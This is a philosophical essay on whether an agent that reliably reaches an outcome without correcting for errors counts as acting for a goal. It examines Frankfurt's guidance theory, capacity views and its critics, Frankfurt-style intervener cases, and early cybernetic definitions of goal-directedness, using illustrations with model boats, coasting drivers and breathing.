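# Reliable Goal Achievement Without Guidance: Does It Count as Acting for a Goal?

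## What it means to reach an outcome without correcting for error

The philosophy of action asks what it is to act. A standard starting point is Ludwig Wittgenstein's question, which opens the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*: what is left if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it? Her arm can also go up because somebody tickles her while she sleeps, and a theory of action should explain how raising an arm differs from this. The most widely held answer, which Donald Davidson developed from the 1960s on, is that a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Harry Frankfurt replied in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement as it happens.

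This disagreement is sharpest over agents and systems that reliably reach an outcome but would do nothing different if things began to go wrong. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, contrasts a leopard, which steers itself all the way to its prey, with a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly, an action "of the point-and-shoot variety". An outcome here is any state of affairs the behaviour brings about, whether or not anyone wants it, and acting for a goal means doing something in order to bring an outcome about. The dispute is over which agents and systems act for a goal, and in particular whether one like the frog pursues the outcome or only produces it.

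### Two questions

Part of the trouble is that people confuse whether the behaviour is directed at the outcome with whether it is the agent's own doing.

Frankfurt's example of a widening pupil shows that a movement can be directed at something without being the person's action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to let in more light, and a mechanism adjusts the opening as conditions change, but the person does not widen them herself. If she raises an arm to stop a bus, that movement is also directed at something, and this time she is the one doing it. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, reports that Frankfurt calls both movements "purposive" but holds that the agent guides only the arm, while a mechanism that cannot be identified with the agent guides the pupils. One can accept this distinction without accepting that guidance explains it. But since the pupil's opening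 is constantly corrected and its widening is still nobody's action, correction alone cannot make a movement the agent's own.

The same distinction applies to other animals. Butterfill's lecture *Mind and Reality* illustrates Frankfurt's point by comparing a spider that scuttles across its web with the same spider when a person picks it up and moves it across. Only the first movement is, in Frankfurt's words, behaviour "attributable to a creature as agent".

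Patients with anarchic hand syndrome cannot control the movements of one of their limbs. Rigato (2019) describes how the hand may unbutton a shirt, often in response to something in the surroundings, without the patient intending it. Unbuttoning a shirt is the kind of thing people do on purpose, so the behaviour looks directed at an outcome, even though it isn't the patient's doing.

A person can also bring about an outcome by acting without acting for the sake of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* uses Davidson's example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, alerting the burglar is something she does, because the same event is intentional under another description, "turning on the light". But she acts in order to light the room, not to alert him, so whether her behaviour is directed at an outcome depends on which outcome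 we mean.

Even in ordinary cases, it can be hard to tell whether a person or one of her subsystems did something. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler insists that a theory of agency must separate the two, since it is the circulatory system, for example, and not the individual that transports nutrients. The distinction is harder to draw when a person reaches for an apple and her motor system works out how far each finger has to bend. Buehler holds that many of the states that represent goals in such movements belong to the motor system alone. Kelley thinks that an unconscious motor representation plausibly counts as the agent's own when it serves one of her conscious aims. This disagreement matters for correction because much of the fine adjustment in a skilled movement happens at this level, and the agent makes those corrections only if these states are hers.

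An agent acts for a goal only if the answer to both questions is yes. So a philosopher who denies that the dependable but unresponsive agent acts for a goal might mean either that its behaviour has no direction or that the direction is not the agent's own. Here, "goal-directed" means only that behaviour has a direction, and does not imply a mind. A sunflower growing toward the sun can be goal-directed in this sense, as Kelley allows, though it has no psychological states.

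### Aims and successes

An aim is a state of the agent that represents an outcome as something to bring about. Kelley defines aiming at something in nearly the same way, as representing it "in a positive or to-be-realized manner". Aims in this sense need not be conscious or take the form of sentences, so many animals can have them.

An agent can have an aim and fail to achieve it, as an archer does when she misses. An agent can also bring about an outcome she did not aim at, as the woman who alerted the burglar did. Less obviously, an agent can aim at an outcome that then occurs for reasons unrelated to her aim. In one of Kelley's examples, a driver forms the intention to turn the steering wheel left, and immediately afterwards a strong wind turns it left. She gets what she aimed at, but she did not control the wheel.

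Even dependable success need not involve control, as Kelley's next example shows. Digestion works dependably despite all sorts of disturbances. A person whose stomach gurgles may form the aim of digesting, and it is no accident that her aim is then met. But she does not control her digestion, because it would have gone on in the same way without the aim. It is also not enough for the aim to make a difference. In a case of Davidson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. His aim of killing the enemy led to the death, but by a route he had never planned, and few people would say that he killed his victim intentionally.

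### A log and two boats

An invented example helps show how little we can learn from a record of success. A river always carries a certain log to a landing stage. Nobody put the log in the water or wants it at the stage. A woman upstream aims a model boat at the stage and releases it, with no way to change its course afterwards. A man beside her launches an identical boat and steers it by remote control.

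A boat succeeds if it lands within 2 metres of the stage. Its drift is the distance the water would push it off target if nobody steered it. This example assumes that drift follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The man's steering halves the remaining error three times, leaving ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ of the drift. The released boat therefore succeeds if its drift is at most 2 metres to either side, while the steered boat succeeds with a drift of up to 16 metres, because an eighth of 16 is 2.

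If the drift is normally distributed, the chance of staying within a limit depends only on how many standard deviations away the limit is. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the drift. In this example, it is 0.5 metres in calm water and 4 metres in rough water.

| Water | Boat | Largest drift allowed | In standard deviations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (0.5 m) | Released | 2 m | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 | 99.99% |
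| Calm (0.5 m) | Steered | 16 m | 16 ÷ 0.5 = 32 | 100%, for all practical purposes |
| Rough (4 m) | Released | 2 m | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 38% |
| Rough (4 m) | Steered | 16 m | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 99.99% |

In calm water, the released boat misses about once in 16,000 launches. Someone who watched a thousand launches of each boat would have a 94% chance of seeing no miss, and could not tell from the results which boat was being steered. The log's results would look at least as good as either boat's.

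Reliability is the rate at which behaviour reaches an outcome across a stated set of circumstances, so the released boat is 99.99% reliable in calm water but 38% reliable in rough water. Reliability in one set of circumstances, whether high or low, does not show whether the behaviour involves correction. In the table, the released boat in calm water has the same success rate as the steered boat in rough water. If the standard deviation rose to 32 metres, the steered boat's limit of 16 metres would be half a standard deviation, and the boat would also succeed only 38% of the time, even with the man correcting as hard as ever.

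We can find out whether anything corrects the boat's course by seeing what happens when it is off course, for instance after a shove halfway down. That would not tell us whether the absence of correction matters, which is a philosophical question. The woman clearly acted for a goal when she launched her boat, since she launched it to get it to the stage. It is harder to say whether an agent acts for a goal when its own behaviour, once begun, continues without correction, as her boat does.

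### When correction can happen

Correction is a change in behaviour made in response to a departure from the outcome, and it can come at four different times.

It can come before launch, in response to a departure that the agent foresees. The woman notices a crosswind and turns the bow a little into it before letting go. It can come during the movement, as when the man steers. (Guidance, in the sense at issue between Frankfurt and his critics, is correction by the agent at this stage, or at least a readiness for it.)

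Correction can also come between attempts. Suppose that in the calm water a steady cross-current pushes every boat 3 metres to the left. The woman's first launch now has only about a 2% chance of success. If she then adjusts her aim after each launch to offset the last miss, her later launches succeed about 99.5% of the time, although she never touches a boat once it is afloat. In rough water with no steady current, the same policy lowers her success rate from 38% to about 28%. The last miss does not help predict the next one there, so correcting for it only adds one random error to another. Correction between attempts can therefore improve reliability when the error is of a kind it can offset, such as a steady drift.

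Finally, correction can lie in a history of learning or selection. Butterfill's lecture notes *Motor Representation and The Problem of Action* give the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's account of habit, on which a reward that follows an action strengthens the connection between the situation and the action, so that the situation later triggers the action. Past outcomes have shaped the behaviour, but the habit includes no representation of the outcome's current value. (Dickinson reserves "goal-directed" for processes that do, a much narrower use than the one adopted here.) With natural selection the history is longer, and the word "correction" fits less well. Frogs whose tongues missed too often presumably left fewer descendants, and the frogs alive today aim better as a result, but no individual frog need have changed what it did.

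The claim that an agent "does not correct" for error is incomplete unless it specifies when. A frog that cannot redirect its tongue in mid-flight may still have aimed carefully, and may shoot differently next time. Theories of action disagree about whether correction at one of these times can substitute for correction at another.

### Why correction may be missing

Sometimes an agent makes no corrections because there is no error. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver who coasts downhill without touching the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He would have intervened if the car had begun to veer. The dispute is about agents who would have done nothing even then, and a record of what happened may not be enough to distinguish them from the driver.

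Those agents fail to correct errors for different reasons. If the boat drifts off course, the woman on the bank might be unable to detect the error because of fog. She might see it but have no remote control to correct it. Or she might see it and have the control, but not care where the boat lands. The boat follows the same path in all three cases, and over many launches it would have the same success rate.

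The cases differ in what would change her behaviour. In the fog, she would steer if she could see the boat, and without a control, she would steer if she had one. Her aim may be fully intact in both cases. If she does not care, neither sight nor a control would make any difference, and one may reasonably wonder whether she still has the aim, or ever had it. Frankfurt's description of the driver already distinguishes these failures by requiring him to be both "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so". An agent who does not care fails the first requirement, while one who cannot detect the error or cannot act on it may fail only the second.

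Not caring is the least clear-cut of the three. The woman might want the boat to reach the stage, but not enough to get up from her bench, in which case she has a weak aim rather than none. Habits are even harder to classify. Someone who drives her usual route to the office on a day off may care a good deal about where she ends up, but her habit turns the wheel regardless. Whether she counts as not caring depends on whether the question is about her or the process that moves her hands, which again raises the question of whose action it is.

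## The view that acting requires guidance by the agent

In *The Problem of Action*, Frankfurt argues that people act only while they are guiding their own movements. On this view, an agent that would do nothing to keep its movements on course is not acting, however reliably those movements lead to some outcome. Frankfurt does not discuss such agents as a group, so it is not obvious exactly which of them his theory excludes.

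Frankfurt starts by objecting to causal theories, which distinguish raising an arm from the arm's merely going up by what happened beforehand. He argues that a person could be fully involved in the events leading up to a movement and yet lose all connection with the movement as soon as it begins. He thinks that someone who is acting stays in touch with his movements for as long as he is making them, and that we cannot tell whether he does by looking only at their causes.

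Di Nucci reports in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Frankfurt does not deny that actions have causes, only that it is "part of the nature of an action" to have causes of a particular kind. A climber's wish to drop his partner may unnerve him so much that he loses his grip on the rope. The movement then has a suitable cause, but on Frankfurt's theory the climber does not act, because he is not guiding his hand.

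### Purposive movements and whose they are

Frankfurt first explains what makes behaviour "purposive", whoever or whatever produces it. Its course must be open to adjustments that make up for interfering forces, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. A steered boat meets both conditions. The current explains why it has drifted, but we have to mention the man with the remote control to explain why the rudder turns. A marble rolling down a gutter fails the second condition. If a knock sends it up one side, it rolls back to the middle, but gravity and the shape of the gutter help to explain both how far up it went and why it came back.

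Purposive behaviour, then, is guided by what Frankfurt calls an "independent causal mechanism". Since the pupil of the eye also has such a mechanism, he adds that for behaviour to be an action, the agent must guide it.

Guiding cannot be another action by the agent, because we would then be explaining action in terms of control and control in terms of action, which Di Nucci points out is circular. He therefore describes guidance as a passive form of control, since a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

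Frankfurt means the theory to apply even to spiders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his example, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and their purpose for the spider is to get from one place to another. This is a problem for causal theories because the spider seems to act without having intentions or reasons. If it does, intentions cannot distinguish action in general, although they might still distinguish the actions that people hold each other responsible for.

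One could reply that spiders do have intentions. Another of Butterfill's lectures, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, asks whether we can be sure that they don't, and refers students to a survey of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. If spiders planned their routes, Frankfurt would need a simpler animal as his example. But his argument would then depend on what biologists found out about that animal, and it would be harder to say that the animal as a whole, and not just some mechanism inside it, was guiding its movements.

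### The driver who coasts

A driver coasting downhill, satisfied with how the car is moving, can guide it without ever touching the controls. *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper critical of Frankfurt, points out that touching them might even make him less likely to arrive. His guidance therefore consists in being prepared to intervene, and able to do so "more or less effectively", rather than in anything he does to the car. Frankfurt thinks the same is true of bodily movements. The mechanisms that stand ready to correct them may never need to, but the movements are purposive because those mechanisms would have corrected them if something had gone wrong.

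Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, doubts that the example shows this much. In a 1997 paper that Di Nucci discusses, Mele argues that the driver, Al, could hardly be satisfied with the car's motion unless he wanted or intended something about it. It is then natural to say that Al coasts because he wants to, and to read this "because" as causal, since normally he would not have coasted without the desire.

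Zhu, in a 2004 paper on passive action, answers that an explanation in terms of someone's reasons need not be causal. Di Nucci adds that Mele shows only that we can attribute to Al an intention to coast, when he needs to show that we must. Perhaps Al intends only to get home, and lets the car roll because this doesn't prevent him from getting there. He has no intention to stop coasting, but that is not the same as having an intention to coast.

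Di Nucci also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. She holds that the bystander fails to jump in because he never formed the intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay put. If Al's coasting is likewise a failure to touch the controls, the lack of an intention to touch them explains it better than any intention he has.

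These answers work against a theory like Davidson's, on which Al's reasons must be about coasting. They are less effective against the view that Al only needs some aim. Di Nucci himself allows that intervening might require an intention to get home. Without such an aim, it is hard to see what would count as the car going wrong, since a driver who wanted to end up in the ditch would make the opposite corrections. And Sartorio's argument at best explains why Al leaves the controls alone, not why he is ready to use them. Being ready to make corrections seems to require an aim, or at least, in a spider, something that plays the same role. So although Frankfurt presents guidance as an alternative to causal theories, it is easier to defend as something an agent needs in addition to an aim.

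### Which agents the theory excludes

Suppose a second driver coasts down the same hill at the same speed, just as satisfied as Al, but a cable has snapped and, unknown to him, neither his steering nor his brakes work. The road is so straight and gentle that 999 cars in 1,000 would reach the bottom safely without anyone touching the controls, and his car does reach it safely. On Frankfurt's theory, Al guides his car and the second driver does not, because only Al is in a position to intervene. This is true however reliable the hill is, and even though the second driver has the same aim as Al and would try to correct the car's course if it veered.

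A third driver has working controls but no longer cares where the car goes. He is able to intervene but not prepared to, so he does not guide the car either. Frankfurt's theory classifies both men the same way, although only the third driver has lost his aim.

Either man may still have acted for a goal at some point. If the driver with the broken cable released the handbrake to get down the hill, he guided his hand as he did so, and releasing the brake was an action whose goal was to reach the bottom. But on this theory, he is not driving the car down. Similarly, the woman who releases her model boat guides it as she launches it, but not after that.

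This raises the question of how far along the chain of events guidance has to reach. Suppose a woman walks across a dark hall towards a door she cannot see. She would catch herself if she stumbled, so she is guiding her steps. But she couldn't tell if she were heading for the wall, so she cannot correct her course towards the door. Yet it would be very odd to deny that she is walking in order to reach it. The theory is therefore most plausible if it requires only that agents guide their movements, and holds that their aims determine what the movements are for.

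Di Nucci sometimes asks for more. In one of his examples Ian fires at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian wanted it to go. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill Jen, and that he would have killed her only if he had controlled the events that led directly to her death, "including the bullet". But no gunman can alter a bullet's course once he has fired. If control of the bullet means being able to intervene in its flight, nobody has ever killed anyone by shooting them. Di Nucci does not accept this, since he allows that when the superhero merely stands by, Ian may have guidance as well. He must then be using "guidance" more loosely than Frankfurt does when he describes the driver. (The same difficulty arises inside the body, with movements too quick for the agent to correct.)

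### Steward, Levy and Di Nucci on what the agent must be able to do

Several philosophers have since developed their own versions of the theory. *Agentially Controlled Action* calls these "mere capacity views", because on each of them an agent can control a movement just by having a certain capacity, whether or not she uses it. In its reconstruction of Frankfurt, a movement is an action if and only if the agent can intervene to make success more likely when it is in danger. This leaves out Frankfurt's requirement that the agent be prepared to intervene. On this reconstruction, therefore, the driver who no longer cares is acting, because he still has the capacity to intervene.

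Zhu's view is the closest to Frankfurt's. He describes action as a relation in which agents guide and control their bodily movements, and holds that we can understand it in terms of the structures that make guidance possible, without attributing a special causal power to agents.

Helen Steward (2012) proposes a wider condition. She holds that a movement is the agent's own because, throughout it, the agent can prevent, stop or reverse it, change its speed or direction, or affect it in some other way. In this way the agent "settles" what her body does. Steward's example is a dancer who does not consciously supervise each movement and may not even be dancing as she would like. The movements are still the dancer's because she could have brought them under direct supervision at any moment.

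Yair Levy (2013) gives the most exact version of this view. He holds that something is an agent's action at a time if and only if she then has both the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop, and to intentionally continue, the bodily movements it involves. Levy takes intentional action as basic rather than analysing it, and uses it to explain less deliberate behaviour, such as walking absent-mindedly or brushing one's teeth out of habit.

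Someone who could halt her swinging arm but not redirect it would satisfy Levy's condition and, it seems, Steward's. She would not satisfy Frankfurt's, because halting the arm does not help it get where it was going. Many agents that do not correct their behaviour when the outcome fails could still choose to stop, and on Steward's and Levy's versions this may be enough for them to count as acting. But the ability to stop does not determine which outcome, if any, they are acting for.

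Di Nucci aims to explain intentional action in particular, and in 2011 he added a condition about knowledge. The agent must be able to intervene if success is in danger, and we must also be able to reasonably expect her to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. In his example, a person calls back a number that appears on her phone. If the number is new and she has no idea whose it is, she does not intentionally call her friend, even if he picks up. If she recognises the number, she calls him intentionally, although her fingers make the same movements in both cases.

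### Passive breathing

The main objection in *Agentially Controlled Action* is that people would be acting nearly all the time if the capacity to intervene were enough for action. Its central example is breathing.

Most breathing is passive. Sensors in the brainstem and near the large arteries monitor the blood, chiefly its carbon dioxide level. When the blood's chemistry strays too far from what the body needs, the brainstem changes the depth and rhythm of breathing through the breathing muscles. This keeps the blood supplied with oxygen despite disturbances, so passive breathing is purposive in Frankfurt's terms. Nearly everyone in the debate, including Di Nucci and Mele, treats it as something that happens in a person rather than something she does.

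Breathing can also be active, for example when someone catches her breath after a run. She relies on the same sensors and largely the same muscles, but she feels out of breath and deliberately breathes more deeply. The commands to those muscles come partly from the motor cortex, which is involved in voluntary movement.

So while she is breathing passively, she can always step in if her oxygen supply is in danger, just as Al can if his car veers. She can also stop and continue her breathing at will, as Levy requires, and she knows or can easily find out how it is going, as Di Nucci requires. Her passive breathing is therefore an action on all of these versions.

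A defender could accept this, but then people would be acting in their sleep, since trouble with breathing can wake them and make them take over. Someone who nearly drowns and temporarily cannot override her breathing would also stop acting until the ability returns. The brainstem and spinal cord can produce the breathing by themselves, and it is hard to believe that the same breathing becomes her action when we add a further mechanism that might never be used.

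Di Nucci and Levy both anticipated this problem and replied that our control over such movements is too limited to count, since nobody can avoid blinking or breathing forever. But nobody can keep an arm raised forever either, and raising an arm is the standard example of an action. The paper adds that some automatic movements have no such limit. People who fear swallowing, often after a traumatic event, can avoid swallowing for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably control his posture indefinitely, though it would make him miserable.

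Active and passive breathing can serve the same goal and draw on the same information, but they have different causes. A defender who says they are different movements, so that the ability to breathe actively is not an ability to intervene in passive breathing, would have to distinguish them by their causes, and capacity views were supposed to do without causes. Requiring the agent to be aware of her ability to intervene does not help. Drivers change gear without thinking about what they would do if it went wrong, so requiring her to have this in mind would exclude too much. If she only has to be able to call it to mind, passive breathing qualifies again.

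One might keep Frankfurt's theory intact by saying that a movement belongs to whatever would make the first corrections to it. On his definition, a guiding mechanism is one whose readiness tends to ensure that the behaviour succeeds. In passive breathing, that mechanism is overwhelmingly the brainstem, and the person steps in only when it isn't coping. When Al's car coasts, only Al is ready to correct it. The proposal therefore separates breathing from coasting without mentioning what actually caused either. But in a skilled reach for an apple, which is an action, the motor system also makes the first corrections. The proposal works only if those corrections count as the agent's own, and Buehler and Kelley disagree about whether they do.

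Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that the dependable agent that never corrects is acting. It shows only that readiness to correct is not enough for action. An agent without that readiness could still fail to act, for the reason Frankfurt gives.

### Small interventions

*Agentially Controlled Action* concludes that agents control a movement only if they actually affect it while it is under way. The paper accepts Frankfurt's view that the causes before a movement do not settle whether the agent controls it, but rejects his appeal to what the agent would have done. It holds that agents make many small interventions that an onlooker would not notice, and draws on three philosophers to explain what these are.

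Wayne Wu argues that acting always involves attention. A person who wants a drink could pick up the glass with either hand and many grips, so she has to select one option and keep selecting throughout the movement. Chandra Sripada emphasizes decisions. He thinks people make them throughout an action, each over a few hundred milliseconds and often with some feeling of choosing.

Buehler uses psychological research to try to work out what it is for an individual, and not just one of her parts, to guide something. Psychologists distinguish attention captured by a loud noise or bright light from attention that a person directs according to her goals, as when she studies one detail of a painting. According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, Buehler holds that a person who directs her attention to part of a task is exercising control over it at that moment. He does not claim that this kind of attention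 is necessary or sufficient for action.

Buehler also explains when a mechanism's guidance is the agent's. The executive system is the part of the mind that coordinates and combines the work of the other parts. He argues that its guidance counts as the agent's because it is unclear how there could be an agent without such coordination. The system that runs passive breathing does not coordinate the other parts in this way. This is a substantial improvement on Frankfurt, who relies on our recognising that the mechanism controlling the pupil is not the person. Someone who thinks guidance requires readiness to intervene, rather than actual intervention, could also adopt Buehler's answer by requiring that the executive system be ready to correct.

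The paper then argues that the coasting driver is less passive than he looks. To know that there is no need to brake, he has to keep watching the road and judging his speed, and these are small exercises of control. If he closed his eyes or let his thoughts drift to an argument at work, he would no longer be in control and would not be acting. Passive breathing involves no such activity. The paper claims that merely attending to one's breathing makes it active, but it supports this claim mostly with the author's own experience.

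This account of the driver is not convincing as it stands. His watching makes no difference to where the car goes. It lets him notice if the car veers, which Frankfurt already requires. The watching therefore looks more like part of the driver's readiness than an alternative to it.

The two theories differ over a driver whose mind wanders on a familiar road, but who would start paying attention again at once if the car began to drift. On Frankfurt's theory he is guiding the car, and according to the paper he is not. Most people would say that he is driving. On both theories, an agent that neither affects nor monitors its behaviour after launch is not acting, so the choice between them doesn't matter in that case.

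### The hidden intervener

Nine years before *The Problem of Action*, Frankfurt (1969) invented a case in which an agent cannot change course but still seems to act. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* used the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently.

Frankfurt begins with a man, Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Any reasonable person would give in to the threat, and so would Jones if he had not already made up his mind. But he acts on his earlier decision, and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. An opponent can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

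To get around this, Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make sure that Jones decides on, and does, what Black wants. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose any method they think would leave Jones no alternative. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it seems unreasonable to excuse him, since everything happened just as it would have without Black.

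Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt cannot consistently hold both the guidance theory and his view of this case. If the action is killing Smith, the case works only if Jones would still have killed Smith had Black stepped in, because otherwise Jones could have avoided killing him. But if Black were manipulating his brain, Jones would no more guide his body's movements than a baton guides a policeman's blow. By Frankfurt's own theory, the killing would then be Black's action and not Jones's. Since Jones would have been about to do something else, Di Nucci thinks we should say that he would have avoided killing Smith.

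Black might nudge Jones's decision without taking over completely, then leave him to carry it out, as a passenger might grab the wheel just long enough to get the car onto the right exit. Di Nucci replies that Jones had been about to decide against killing, so he would presumably turn back once he was free. Black would then have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over. If Jones instead went along with the killing, Black would only have to keep watch, as in the original situation.

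Frankfurt's defenders also point out that Black might be responding to something Jones does not control, such as a facial twitch that always comes before a certain decision. Di Nucci answers that this does not matter, because Jones would have refrained from killing Smith if Black had left him alone.

Di Nucci's argument depends on how Black would intervene. Someone who acts under a threat still guides his movements, and it seems that someone under a hypnotic compulsion might too. If a stranger jogged his arm, he would steady it and aim again. He could not refrain from the killing, but he could correct his movements if they went off course, which is what Frankfurt's definition requires. Di Nucci writes as though guidance included the ability to prevent or inhibit the action, which is much closer to Steward's version. If Black works Jones's muscles directly, Di Nucci's conclusion is hard to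 reject. In the other versions, the two halves of Frankfurt's work are compatible.

They are also compatible in what actually happens. Black would intervene only to block a change of mind. If Jones's first shot went wide, Black would be delighted to see him correct it, so Jones keeps all the guidance that Frankfurt requires. But Jones may have lost the ability to stop, which is a challenge for Steward and Levy.

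### Whether agents must be able to refrain

Steward takes up this challenge in a 2009 paper, arguing that an action is the exercise of a "two-way power", a power to do something or not to do it, so nobody can perform a particular action without being able to refrain from it. If Black had intervened, Jones's body would have made the same movements, but Jones would not have acted. So Jones had the power to refrain from the action he actually performed, even though he could not have done anything else instead.

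Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Cases like Frankfurt's require that something could cause an agent to perform an action he cannot avoid performing. Alvarez argues that this is inconsistent with our concept of acting. If Black's influence on Jones really were irresistible, the result would be more like a reflex than like something Jones did.

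In *Agency without Avoidability*, Shabo defends Frankfurt against the view that actions must be avoidable by considering determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If deterministic causes make actions unavoidable, this view implies that nobody in a deterministic world has ever done anything. For all we know, our world is deterministic, and Shabo finds it absurd that physicists might discover that no one has ever raised a hand at an auction.

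The other option is to say that such actions are avoidable. But many philosophers want to answer Frankfurt because they believe that determinism rules out moral responsibility. They traditionally argue that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise, and that determinism takes that ability away. If determinism leaves actions avoidable, this argument fails too.

Shabo himself says that his dilemma applies only to people who hold the traditional argument, as Steward does. Alvarez takes no side on determinism, and can say that causes make an action unavoidable only if they are irresistible in some stronger sense. Shabo replies briefly to her that behaviour arising from a severe addiction or phobia may be both unavoidable and an action. This seems right, and the guidance theory helps to explain why. An addict who cannot help reaching for the drug still guides the movement, since he will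 reach around whatever is in the way.

### Blocked capacities

To test whether action requires the ability to make corrections, we need an intervener who would prevent them. Suppose Black is hiding in the back of Al's car with a switch that locks the steering and the brakes. He will press it the moment Al reaches for the controls. Al watches the road, the car stays on course, and Black never presses the switch.

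If Al's capacity to intervene depends on what would happen if he tried, he doesn't have it, because any attempt would fail. He is then no more guiding the car than the driver with the broken cable. Yet everything happens as it would have without Black in the back seat, and in 1969 Frankfurt treated this as a reason to ignore Black. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and one could hold that Al is responsible for where the car goes without guiding it there, but it is hard to believe that Al stopped driving when Black got in.

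Philosophers who write about dispositions say that a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam would keep it from breaking if someone dropped it. Di Nucci suggests that we might also understand guidance as a disposition, which an agent can have without displaying it. Al would then keep his capacity for guidance, and Black would only be ready to stop him from using it.

The suggestion needs a limit, since the driver with the broken cable has not lost his driving skills either, and he is not guiding his car. The difference seems to be that Al's hands are still connected to the wheels. Black would break the connection if Al tried to use it, but he has not broken it yet. If this is what matters, guidance depends on the actual connections between agent and movement, and not simply on what would happen if something went wrong. Frankfurt's talk of a mechanism that stands ready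 fits this reading quite well. On this reading, however, we cannot tell whether an agent is guiding its behaviour just by asking whether the behaviour would have changed, because the answer is no for both drivers and only Al is driving.

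## The view that goal-directed systems must compensate for disturbances

Frankfurt begins with agents and asks how they relate to their movements, whereas an older group of theories defines goal-directedness by how a system behaves, without reference to agents. If this works, the same definition will cover a falcon, a heat-seeking missile and a kidney, and we can settle whether behaviour is directed at an outcome before asking whose behaviour it is. Most of these theories require a goal-directed system to compensate for disturbances, which would exclude a system that reliably reaches its outcome without correcting for them. The paper that started the tradition did not draw this conclusion.

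### Purpose with and without feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow classify behaviour by repeatedly dividing it in two. They first separate active behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy, from passive behaviour, and then divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

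Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. When it does, signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way, as in a torpedo that homes in on a ship. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls only this class "teleological". In the other class, no signals from the goal alter the behaviour once it has begun. The paper's examples include a machine set to hit a luminous object, although the machine cannot detect light, and a snake's strike at a frog.

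So the paper separates having a purpose from correcting errors during the behaviour, but only partly, because the authors also think signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. For example, somebody had to find out where the luminous object was before anyone could set the blind machine.

The blind machine also helps to explain why later philosophers wanted a stricter definition. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought that a machine's organisation, not its designer's intentions, determined its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people, although its designer never intended this. The homing torpedo's organisation connects it to the ship, since the torpedo would turn if the ship turned. But a machine that cannot sense light has nothing inside it that connects it to a lamp rather than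 to the wall behind the lamp. If the machine has a purpose, that purpose seems to come from the person who set it.

Feedback does not guarantee success either. The 1943 paper describes machines with "undamped" feedback, which can overshoot their target repeatedly and never settle. Such a machine always fails despite constantly correcting itself, which makes it the opposite of a system that succeeds reliably without correction.

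### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined goal-directedness in terms of what he called "directive correlation". Suppose a gun automatically follows an aircraft. The aircraft's course affects both where the aircraft will be and where the gun points, and the two match, so the shell hits. They would also have matched if the aircraft had taken any of a range of other courses. In general, a response is directively correlated with a circumstance if an earlier factor influences both and if, for any value of that factor within a certain range, the response would be the one that produces the outcome in the resulting circumstance.

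Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) emphasizes plasticity. He used the term "variancy" for the range of circumstances in which a system would reach its goal. A system is plastic if it can reach the same goal in different circumstances, often by different causal routes.

Ernest Nagel required goal-directed systems to be persistent as well as plastic. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives Nagel's definitions of both terms. A system is plastic with respect to a state if it can reach that state along alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to prevent it from reaching that state.

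The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. In Bedau's description, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the level rises, and both organs change their rates to bring it down. If the animal sweats, the level falls, and both organs adjust to raise it. The system is plastic because it returns to 90% from above or below, with varying contributions from the two organs. It is persistent because a drink or a run would leave the level too high or too low if the organs did not adjust.

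A hypothetical animal shows how a system can be plastic without being persistent. At dawn it measures the water in its blood and sets its organs to remove any surplus above 90% by dusk, 12 hours later. If the level is 92%, they lower it by a sixth of a percentage point an hour, and if it is 91%, by half that. The animal therefore reaches 90% from different starting points. But it takes no further measurements, so if a drink at noon raises the level by one percentage point, the animal ends the day at 91%. An animal that measured continuously and halved any error every hour would end the day at about 90.02%. Without the drink, both animals would be at 90% by dusk.

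Under the 1943 classification, the first animal's regulation is purposeful behaviour without feedback. Sommerhoff's definition also seems to include it, because the level at dawn determines both the size of the surplus and the speed at which the organs remove it, and the two match across a range of levels. Its variancy, in Braithwaite's sense, would be smaller than the other animal's but still large enough for plasticity. Only Nagel's definition excludes it, because the first animal does not compensate for the drink.
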